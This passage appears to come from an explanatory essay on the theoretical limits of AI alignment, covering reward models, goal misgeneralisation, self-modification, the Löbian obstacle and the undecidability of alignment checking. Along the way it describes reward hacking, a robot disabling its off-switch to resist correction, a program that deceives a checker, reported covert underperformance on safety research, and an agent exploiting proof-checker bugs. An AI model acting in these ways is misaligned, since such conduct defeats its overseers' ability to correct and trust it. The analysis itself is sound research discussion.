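People might try to avoid a bad proxy by telling the AI everything they value. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, works out how much communication this could take. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M objectives, each of which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

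The agents in the basic model are honest and perfectly rational, and they have unlimited computing power. Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of reaching agreement still takes at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) bits,

where Ω means "at least some constant times". Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but the formula supports this only if the number of objectives is astronomically large. For two agents, a million objectives and a tolerance of 1/1024, the formula gives 40 million bits times the constant, which is five megabytes if the constant is about one. The bound becomes prohibitive if people need a separate objective for each state of a complicated world.

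The number of states matters for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs and no single bit changes the likelihood of a message by more than a fixed factor. Let ν measure how far apart their beliefs are at the start. Under some conditions on what each agent knows, the bound rises to

Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits.

A kitchen with fifty appliances, each either on or off, has about 10¹⁵ states. With two agents, two objectives and a ν of 0.1, the bound is about 900 trillion bits times the constant. The agents can always reach agreement eventually, since Nayebi also gives a method that takes at most O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages.

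These are worst cases. Two people can agree about a kitchen without discussing 10¹⁵ states, because most of what they care about depends on a few features. Rare dangers are harder. Agents that learn about one another's beliefs by sampling may need at least about 1/ν samples to detect a difference of size ν, so a disagreement about a one-in-a-million event may take a million samples to find. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large state space, but his proof shows only that some rare states will go unchecked. A system could exploit those states, but the proof doesn't show that it will. He recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating checks on the states that matter most for safety, and he has proved a separate theorem about using such a set to make an agent accept correction.

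An AI could also share its owner's estimate of how good every state is and still pursue some other goal.

### What a generalisation bound promises

Suppose, then, that the written objective is exactly right. Learning theory offers guarantees, called generalisation bounds, about how a system trained on a sample will do on new cases. A simple one applies to a learner that chooses among K possible rules and finds one that makes no mistakes on n independent training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate on new cases from the same source is at most

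(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / n.

To see why, call this rate r. A rule that errs more often than r gets all n examples right with probability below (1 − r)ⁿ, which is less than e⁻ʳⁿ. There are at most K such rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets every example right is below K·e⁻ʳⁿ, which equals δ for the given r. If the coffee robot chooses among a million rules and makes no mistakes in 20,000 kitchens, its makers can be 99 per cent confident that it errs in fewer than one new kitchen in a thousand.

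Bounds based on counting rules work badly for large neural networks. With a billion weights of 16 bits each, the same formula would require about eleven trillion examples for the same error rate. Theorists have developed subtler measures of a network's flexibility, but the resulting bounds also concern how often the system makes mistakes. They give no information about why the robot does the right thing in, say, 99.9 per cent of kitchens.

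Maier and colleagues use "objective satisfaction assumption" for the belief that a trained system actually optimises its training objective. They divide the shortfall from ideal behaviour into three parts. Approximation error arises because no setting of the network's weights gives ideal behaviour, estimation error because the training sample differs from the world, and optimisation error because training doesn't find the best weights for the sample. They argue that all three are above zero in practice. This is slightly too strong, since stopping training early sometimes produces a system that does better on new cases than the best fit to the sample would, which makes the optimisation error negative. But the total is never negative, and they are right that estimation error is the most troubling part, because more computing power can bring a system closer to the best score on its sample, but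 that score may be the wrong target if the sample is misleading.

Even a shortfall of zero would not reveal the system's final goal, because many goals recommend the same actions in the same cases.

### When the cases change

Generalisation bounds usually assume that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose they don't. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in training, q(x) its probability in use, and m(x) the chance that the robot makes a mistake in it. Then

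error in use = Σ q(x)·m(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)]·p(x)·m(x) ≤ w × error in training,

where w is the largest value of the density ratio q(x)/p(x), and both errors are averages over the whole distribution. If the error in training is 0.1 per cent and w is 200, the error in use could be as high as 20 per cent.

The limit can be reached. Suppose one training kitchen in a thousand contains a toddler, and the robot makes mistakes in exactly those kitchens. Its makers then sell it to families, and one in five of their kitchens contains a toddler. The error rate rises from 0.1 to 20 per cent, although the robot has not changed. If no training kitchen had contained a toddler, the ratio of the share of kitchens with toddlers in use to the share in training would be infinite, and there would be no guarantee.

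Developers rarely know the ratio, because they can't list the cases the system will meet. Situations where an AI system is certain that nobody is testing it may be common in use but almost absent from training. The system can also change the distribution by acting, as recommender systems do when they shift their users' tastes. Maier and colleagues expect such feedback to grow as AI systems become more powerful.

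### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Optimisation can make the worst case likely. Developers often train a reward model to predict human judgements and then train a policy to score highly on that model. Suppose the coffee robot's reward model has learned from 1,000 equally common kinds of plan and is exactly right about 999 of them, the best of which is worth 0.9. The remaining plan is to tape a photograph of a full cup over the camera. It is worth 0 but gets a predicted reward of 1, so a policy that maximises predicted reward would choose it.

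The model's average error is only 0.001, but the robot picks the photograph and its regret is 0.9. This plan was one case in a thousand in training but is the only case in use, so w is 1,000 and the bound allows an error of 100 per cent. If the plan had been one case in a million in training, the average error would be 0.000001 and the regret would still be 0.9. So no average error above zero is low enough to guarantee low regret.

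A limit on the error for every plan would also limit the regret. If the predicted reward is always within 0.01 of the true reward, the regret is at most 0.02. But a finite sample of human judgements cannot establish such a limit for plans unlike any in the sample, unless the developers make further assumptions about how rewards vary from plan to plan.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before release. They also noted in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

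### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of inner misalignment in a small network playing CoinRun, the game in which Ward and colleagues studied intention. Langosco and colleagues rewarded the network only for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. Even after the coin moved, the network usually ran to the right-hand end, as Ward and colleagues' agent did, and it still dodged enemies and obstacles on the way.

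Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent shows it if it earns little reward in a new environment and its behaviour there is easier to predict by assuming it pursues some reward function than by assuming it has no goal. This agent kept its skills and used them for something else, unlike an agent that fell into pits because it had lost a skill.

An agent can often succeed without having learned the intended goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, since an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than because it had partly learned the right goal.

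Langosco and colleagues produced other kinds of wrong goal in mazes. They trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had apparently learned to seek the colour and not the shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting keys had been a good instrumental goal in training, and the agent kept doing it even when the extra keys were useless.

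A trained agent may not even have a single learned goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the component of the CoinRun agent that chose actions had learned to move right, while the component that estimated future reward had learned to value a location.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's performance when the coin was moved. The density ratio suggests why. When the coin was always at the end in training, nearly all the test levels could not occur in training, so the ratio was infinite. With 2 per cent of coins placed at random, every test level was at least one fiftieth as common in training as in the test, so the ratio was at most 50. An agent that missed the coin in 0.1 per cent of the training levels would then miss it in at most 5 per cent of the test levels.

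Agents sometimes do better than any such bound guarantees. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level and then pursued coins anywhere in the level. The ratio was still infinite, so this success depended on how the network happened to generalise and did not follow from any theorem.

The remedy also depends on knowing what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew the coin's position was the problem because they had designed the experiment that way. Developers of large models may notice an unwanted disposition without knowing what produced it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that an unintended disposition in one of its models had grown during training, and that the company had not found the exact cause.

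### Regret bounds and irreversible harm

Generalisation bounds treat training and use as separate stages, but an agent that keeps learning can do damage while it learns. To address this, *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018), by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, aims for a mathematical theory of learning agents in which claims about safety become theorems, typically regret bounds. A regret bound limits how much reward an agent loses over its whole life compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

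Most regret bounds assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Suppose the coffee robot finds two unlabelled buttons. One makes coffee and the other permanently breaks the machine, and the robot can learn which is which only by pressing one. Whatever its policy, under at least one of the two possible arrangements of the buttons, it has at least an even chance of losing all its future coffee. Its expected regret over *n* days is then at least *n*/2, so no learning algorithm can guarantee that the average loss will shrink. Kosoy calls such irreversible mistakes traps.

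A robot that doesn't know which button on a coffee machine is fatal could ask its owner to press one and watch. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a regret bound for agents that can occasionally hand a decision to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a best action with at least some minimum probability. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and the agent must start with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Within those limits, the result is real progress on the coffee machine problem, because the agent learns to act well without having to find out by experiment which button is fatal.

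However, a regret bound can guarantee that the robot will disable its off-switch. In the earlier example, the robot expects 0.9 cups each morning if it leaves its switch alone and 0.98 if it disables it. If the owner restores the switch every night, each morning on which the robot leaves it alone adds at least 0.08 to its regret. If a theorem limits the total regret over *n* mornings to √*n*, the limit for 10,000 mornings is 100, so the robot can leave its switch alone on at most 1,250 of them. The theorem that guarantees the robot will learn to make coffee well therefore also guarantees that it will disable its switch on at least 8,750 mornings.

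Kosoy's agenda includes learning what the user values, and a reward function that counted losing the switch as a serious harm would reverse this calculation. A careful owner who never touches the switch would then be a suitable advisor. Under a reward for coffee alone, the same owner never takes the best action and so fails to meet the theorem's conditions. But even with the better reward function, a limit of 100 on total regret would allow one disaster that adds 50, unless the theorem also limits single losses. The reward function also determines whether losing the switch counts as a disaster, so somebody still has to get it right.

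## Whether a final goal survives self-modification and the building of successors

Suppose training has given the coffee robot exactly the goal its makers intended, and the robot can now rewrite its own code and design its replacement. Its makers also need a guarantee that the goal will survive these changes. That depends on whether the robot would want to keep its goal and whether it could know that a successor shared it.

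### Why an agent would protect its goal

Omohundro argued that a capable agent would want to keep its final goal. His argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent knows that it can change its final goal.
2. It can foresee what it would do with a different goal.
3. It would achieve less of its present goal if it had a different one.
4. It judges every option, including a change of goal, by its present goal.

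Suppose the robot expects to make 300 cups of coffee next month with its present goal, and 20 if it switches to filling teapots. It now values only coffee, so it keeps its goal, however many teapots it would otherwise fill. The third premise fails if, for example, a millionaire promises 1,000 cups of coffee to any robot that switches to filling teapots. The robot should then switch. But the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and not every agent that maximises something satisfies it.

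Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three agents that value plans differently.

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
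- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will follow its present policy whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

Suppose making coffee gives the robot an average utility of 0.8 a day, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. Making coffee forever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The robot could instead make today's coffee and replace its utility function with one that assigns every day a utility of 1, after which it would never make coffee again.

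| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can never do better than to change its utility function so that everything has the highest possible utility. They imagine a chess program that makes this change by exploiting a bug in its text interface. In the worst case, the program would then act only to keep itself running so that it continues to receive the maximum score. The ignorant agent has no incentive to make this change or to avoid damaging itself.

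The theorem about the realistic agent formalizes Omohundro's conclusion. If the agent's first policy is optimal, then in every situation that actually arises, every policy it later adopts scores as well on the original utility function as the first would have. To prove this one step at a time, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the new policy has lower expected utility than the old one, and the agent rejects it.

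*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent would not change its utility function, but the proof assumed that the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, so their theorem covers every optimal realistic agent.

They also admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the definition of a realistic agent includes the right way to value the future. The theorem is useful mainly because the other two agents show what happens when each part of that definition is missing. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that it appears to win, because tampering would change what the program observes and leave its utility function intact. A realistic agent will also resist correction of a wrong goal. If its makers meant its utility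 function to change as it learned more about their values, it would prefer to keep its first guess at those values.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Once the coffee robot's goal has changed to making teapots, it is not irrational for it to make less coffee. Abandoning a goal makes the agent worse at achieving that goal, but on their view the agent never thereby fails to take the means to a goal it still has.

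The natural reply is that the robot still has coffee as its goal when it decides to rewrite its code, and it can foresee that the rewrite will mean less coffee. Rewriting the code would therefore serve that goal as badly as smashing the coffee machine. The objection is more convincing for an agent that loses interest in its goal without choosing to, as people do.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter objected that the dispute is only about the word "goal". The commenter thought the systems to worry about are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Someone who cares in that way would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, regardless of whether philosophers think taking it is rational.

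This reply seems right about the agents the theorem describes. A realistic agent evaluates a change of goal by its present goal, and so keeps that goal whether or not giving it up would count as irrational. But the objection does show that the fourth premise is an assumption about how an agent works, and that it doesn't follow from the agent being good at achieving things. A trained system might pursue a goal competently and still not use it to decide whether to accept a new one.

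### Accepting a successor only on proof

Everitt and colleagues' agent can work out everything that its future selves would do. An agent that builds a cleverer successor can't, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as clever. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, as the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did. They could not foresee its moves, but they knew from its code that it was trying to win. MIRI's *New report* (2015), introducing a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this Vingean reflection. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, but considered proofs the best available mathematical model of abstract reasoning.

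*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent of this kind. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted program that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggestion only if the program supplies a formal proof that the suggested action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

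A problem arises when the program suggests switching on a successor that works the same way. The agent's makers trust the design because they believe that whatever its formal theory proves is true. To reuse their argument, the agent would need to prove this about its own theory.

Call the theory T, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ", which mathematicians can express as a statement about numbers within T itself. Löb's theorem, which Levine states for ordinary arithmetic, is as follows:

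If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that T can already prove.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ ("if T proves ψ, then φ"). If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and the two together give φ. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. Now suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. Then T proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. It therefore also proves □ψ, and so it proves φ.

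Suppose the coffee robot may act only when T proves the action safe, and it wants to switch on a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The robot needs a proof in T that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take an action *b* only if T proves "*b* is safe".
3. It can't predict which action the successor will choose. To conclude that the action will be safe, it needs T to prove, for every *b*, that if T proves "*b* is safe" then *b* is safe.
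4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is safe, including pouring boiling water over the owner.

For the robot to trust the successor's proofs on every subject, T must prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every φ, including "0 = 1", so T is inconsistent. A robot with a consistent theory therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

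The obstacle also protects the agent from a serious mistake, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrate with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. If it trusts its own future reasoning, it can conclude that waiting is safe, because tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. The same argument works tomorrow and every day after that, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete the argument, so it presses the button today. Any remedy for the obstacle has to let the agent trust its successors enough to build them, but not so much that it puts things off forever.

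### Weaker theories and other partial remedies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest way around the obstacle is to let each successor use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₇ can prove that a successor's proofs in T₆ are trustworthy. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and the line continues down to T₀. A robot that uses T₀ can't approve any successor by this method, so the line ends after seven rewrites.

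The robot's makers could start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ instead. But in Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that leaves its code unchanged is also choosing a successor, and needs the same justification. If the robot made one such choice every second, it would use up a million theories in less than twelve days.

A further remedy, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same axioms, which contain a number κ whose value is left open. Suppose each robot has to prove that there will be no disaster for the next κ days. When tomorrow's robot proves this, today's robot may conclude only that there will be no disaster for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If today is also safe, that makes κ days from today, which is what today's robot had to prove. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, the method avoids the procrastination paradox, whereas an alternative called Marcello's Waterfall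 does not. However, the robots prove only that disaster will not happen within κ days, not that it will never happen. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* accordingly claims in its abstract only to have partially addressed the underlying puzzles.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising result, in which each theory in an infinite sequence can trust the next, so the agent never runs out of theories. The trust extends only to statements of the form "at every time *t*, P holds", where a computer can check P for each *t*. This includes "the robot has not burned down the kitchen by time *t*" but not "somebody will press the button one day", so the agent can't use this trust to justify waiting. The method also works for an agent that discounts future utility, because events after a late enough date can change the total very little. But it requires a world and a utility function that a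 computer could in principle calculate exactly, and it excludes goals about what happens eventually.

Other researchers replaced proof with probability. As Demski recounts, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might be 99 per cent sure that its successor's conclusions are true without being able to prove it. Using probability doesn't by itself avoid the opposite danger, the procrastination paradox. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to get round the obstacle, but it had the paradox in almost the same form.

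Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a more developed theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Levine explains it as a stock market for mathematical sentences. Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for a sentence, such as "the successor's program will press the switch", while a slow process keeps publishing new theorems. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast program and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits. If the prices kept being wrong in the same way, and a fast program could exploit the error, some trader would make unlimited profits, so the error must eventually disappear.

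However, the guarantee concerns only the long run. The market may misprice any given sentence today, and Demski notes that its early prices can be almost anything. A robot deciding this afternoon whether to switch on its successor gets no bound on the chance that it is wrong. Logical induction is also only a theory of belief, and an agent needs a way to turn its beliefs into actions that it will not later want to change.

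### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

Some ways of making decisions give an agent a reason to rewrite itself even if its goal is fine. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $100, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. An ordinary agent gains nothing by paying once it has seen heads, so it will want to rewrite itself before the toss to make sure it pays.

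Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study updateless agents, which choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Researchers say that an agent's properties "tile" when the agent has no motive to change them, by analogy with a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose the robot considers soldering its circuits now so that it will choose action *b* tomorrow. If only the robot's behaviour affects the results, this is worth the same as pretending to solder them and choosing *b* tomorrow anyway. The robot knows that tomorrow it will make the choice it judges best, which is at least as good as *b*, so it has nothing to gain from forcing a choice now. It needs to know only how it will choose, not which action it will choose, so the theorem partly provides what Vingean reflection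 requires.

The assumptions are severe. Each modification can change the robot's response to only one observation, and can't make the robot modify itself again. The robot's judgements about today's action must also agree with its judgements about tomorrow's, so that it can't get stuck with two choices that are each sensible given the other but bad together. The most awkward assumption is that the robot can estimate the value of tomorrow's choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which Demski and his co-authors compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their theorems as mathematical sketches, and conjecture that a modified form of logical induction could make them more realistic.

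*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the chess assumption. If the robot's estimate of tomorrow's choice may be wrong by up to ε, it never prefers a self-modification by more than ε, so the proof doesn't magnify the error. The motive to self-modify vanishes only if the error shrinks towards zero as the robot learns, for all possible modifications at once. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar compromise for language models that improve themselves, replacing exact self-verification with the weaker requirement that a system approximately trust its successor for a limited time.

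### Successors that nobody has proved correct

Developers train today's successors, and their proofs, if any, don't cover the new system's goals. For these successors, the robot's argument fails before Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle. The obstacle arises in the second and third steps, where the robot can read in its successor's code that the successor acts only on proofs, and then has to trust those proofs. A trained network's weights contain no such rule.

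Everitt and colleagues assume that whoever makes a modification knows what it does to the goal. Their agent picks its next utility function from a list. This assumption fails when a human developer trains a successor or an AI system trains its own replacement, because either can pick only the training objective, not the goal that results. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

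An agent that cares only about its present goal may knowingly risk losing that goal. Suppose a coffee robot makes 100 cups a week and could train a successor that will make 300 if it acquires the same goal and none if it doesn't. Training the successor maximises expected coffee whenever the chance that it acquires the goal is above one in three. So even a robot with a perfect goal, sound beliefs and every motive to preserve that goal might accept an almost two-in-three chance of losing it. The owner, who also cares about what a failed successor would do instead of making coffee, may want far better odds.

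Developers could avoid relying on the network's goal by using the network as the untrusted program in Fallenstein and Soares's design, with a checker that accepts only proved improvements. The Löbian obstacle then returns, because each successor again acts on proofs. The method also rejects many good changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simple measure of success, any such checker that never accepts a bad update must miss infinitely many good ones. Above all, someone would have to define the expected utility of a real-world action precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

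In practice, developers accept a new version if it does better on tests. Moser and colleagues show how a series of such improvements can make a system worse. In their example, a system solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for a timed test, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another of the slow ones. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the system can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. This can happen without anyone trying to cheat. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but Moser and colleagues leave open how fast such losses can build up if the system adapts to the timetable of longer tests.

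A fixed test also limits how far a system can improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) calls the test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". The paper's system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, is named after Schmidhuber's design, but its tests evolve with the agent and get harder as it improves. This removes the ceiling but leaves no fixed standard for comparing the tenth version with the first. To show that the original goal had survived, the developers would need a separate argument that the tests still measured it.

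## Why no general test can certify every AI system

Theorems from the 1930s and 1950s show that nobody can write a universal checker, a program that reads the code of any AI system, including any successor, and always answers correctly whether the system is aligned (behaves as its makers want). The coffee robot's owner could have run such a checker before installing each update. It would have avoided the weakness of fixed tests, which measure only what their designers thought to include. However, the theorems rule out much less than some recent papers suggest.

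To keep the question simple, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suppose that somebody has already written a judge. This is a program that looks at an input to an AI system and the system's output, and approves or rejects the pair. A system is aligned if the judge would approve its output for every possible input. The argument against a universal checker then has three premises:

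1. Alignment depends only on what a program does, that is, on which output it gives for each input.
2. Some programs are aligned and others are not.
3. An AI system may be any program.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, provided that the property depends only on what programs do and that some programs have it and others lack it. If an AI system can be any program, then no procedure can decide for every AI system whether it is aligned. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about whether a program will harm people.

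### A robot that depends on another program

Rice's theorem rests on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then somebody could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

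For any program M, we can build a coffee robot that runs M for one more step after each cup and disables its off-switch if M ever stops. A checker that could tell whether any given robot will ever disable its off-switch could also tell whether any given program will ever stop, which is impossible. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses an agent of this kind to prove that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever resist correction. He calls the proof a simple reduction that may already be folklore in a summary of his work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*.

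The answer is obvious for some choices of M and extremely hard to find for others. Suppose M searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stops if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that there are none, and Andrew Wiles proved him right in the 1990s. A robot built around this M will never disable its switch, but nobody knew how to show this before Wiles's proof.

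A system could also defeat a checker directly. Melo and colleagues describe a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs that copy on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it.

### Finding a violation and proving that there is none

Safety claims and claims of danger have different logical forms. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, write them roughly as follows:

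- **Unsafe:** there is an input *x* and a number of steps *s* such that the program, run on *x* for *s* steps, commits a violation.
- **Safe:** for every input *x* and every number of steps *s*, the program, run on *x* for *s* steps, commits no violation.

Logicians call "there is" claims of this kind Σ₁ and "for every" claims Π₁. One bad run proves that a robot is unsafe, and anybody can check it by repeating the run, but no finite list of good runs proves that a robot is safe.

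A tester could try every input for longer and longer times, and would eventually find any violation that exists. If the robot were safe, the search would never end, and the tester could never distinguish it from an unsafe robot whose violation is still to come. Suppose the tester calculates a limit in advance for each robot, and declares the robot safe if no violation appears within it. Kang and Kim prove that this procedure will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe robot programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a table listing them could correct it, and the corrected procedure would be a universal checker. The proof works however the tester chooses the inputs. A trained AI attacker may find far more violations in the same time, but its failure to find one still doesn't prove safety.

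A proof of safety is also finite, and anybody can check it. The owner could therefore run two searches side by side, one for a violation and one for a proof of safety in a fixed theory such as ordinary set theory. Provided the theory proves no false safety claims, the two searches would form a universal checker if one or the other succeeded for every robot. No universal checker exists, so some safe robots have no proof of safety in such a theory. This is a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

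For claims of this form, the theory only needs to be consistent. If it proved that an unsafe robot was safe, it would contradict itself, because a proof that follows the bad run step by step would show that the robot was unsafe. All safety proofs in set theory therefore share one unproved assumption, that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians have studied for a century.

The program that checks the proofs may be less reliable. The claim that it never accepts a faulty proof is itself a "for every" claim about a program. Kang and Kim report that recent versions of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several errors that could have let it accept false proofs. An OpenAI agent had exploited one of these errors in two ways to "prove" a contradiction.

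Some parts of alignment have a more complicated form than safety. For example, no finite record can refute the claim that every coffee order eventually arrives, because a missing cup may still come. If the claim includes a deadline, one late order refutes it.

### Goals inside the program

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's input-output behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that questions about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, fall outside the theorem. A final goal defined as a representation inside a network also falls outside it. A lookup table and a search for the highest reward may produce the same outputs, in which case any property the theorem covers belongs to both or neither.

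This exception helps less than it may seem to, because the argument from the halting problem also works without Rice's theorem. Suppose the robot stores two goals, coffee and teapots, and switches from coffee to teapots if M stops. Anyone who can read the code can see both goals, but the teapot goal will guide the robot only if M stops. A useful definition of a goal should take account of what the stored quantity does, so it will run into the same difficulty for arbitrary programs.

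The robot's makers can avoid having to decide the halting problem by refusing to build any robot that stores a second goal, whether or not that goal would ever become active. They would reject some harmless robots as a result.

### Programs built to be provable

The premise that an AI system may be any program is the easiest to reject, because developers choose which programs to build. Melo and colleagues call "arbitrary" the key word in the undecidability result. They recommend starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Developers can build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof that it has the property.

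Their simplest design is a filter. It runs the judge on the output of a network that always produces one, and replaces any output the judge rejects with one it approves. The coffee robot's filter could replace any command to touch the switch with a command to stay still. The filtered system is aligned by construction, but only by the judge's criteria. Somebody has to write the judge, and it must approve at least one available output in every situation. Even staying still may be unsafe, for example when the robot is holding a kettle over somebody's hand.

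A filter may also fail when the system acts repeatedly. The judge might approve every command to put down a coffee tin, even though the tins eventually form a wall around the switch. To prevent this, the judge would have to assess whole sequences of actions, but a sequence is never complete if the robot runs for ever. Melo and colleagues therefore want AI systems to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps, for example by using a counter that forces them to stop.

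Guaranteed halting alone does not make alignment decidable, despite the title of the journal version of their paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Suppose a robot receives a number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, disables its switch if M has stopped by then, and shuts down. This robot always halts, but deciding whether any *n* will make it disable its switch requires solving the halting problem. The makers must also limit the size of the inputs, as Melo and colleagues do in their worked example.

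A proof can sometimes do without either limit. The usual method, described by Kang and Kim, is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out a violation. Suppose the coffee robot starts on the far side of the kitchen, and its motor code rejects every movement that would bring its gripper within 20 centimetres of the switch. If the robot must be closer than that to damage the switch, it will never damage it, however long it runs and whatever inputs it receives. The proof also covers the robot that runs M after each cup, because the motor code rejects these movements whether or not M stops.

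### Finite machines and impossible lists

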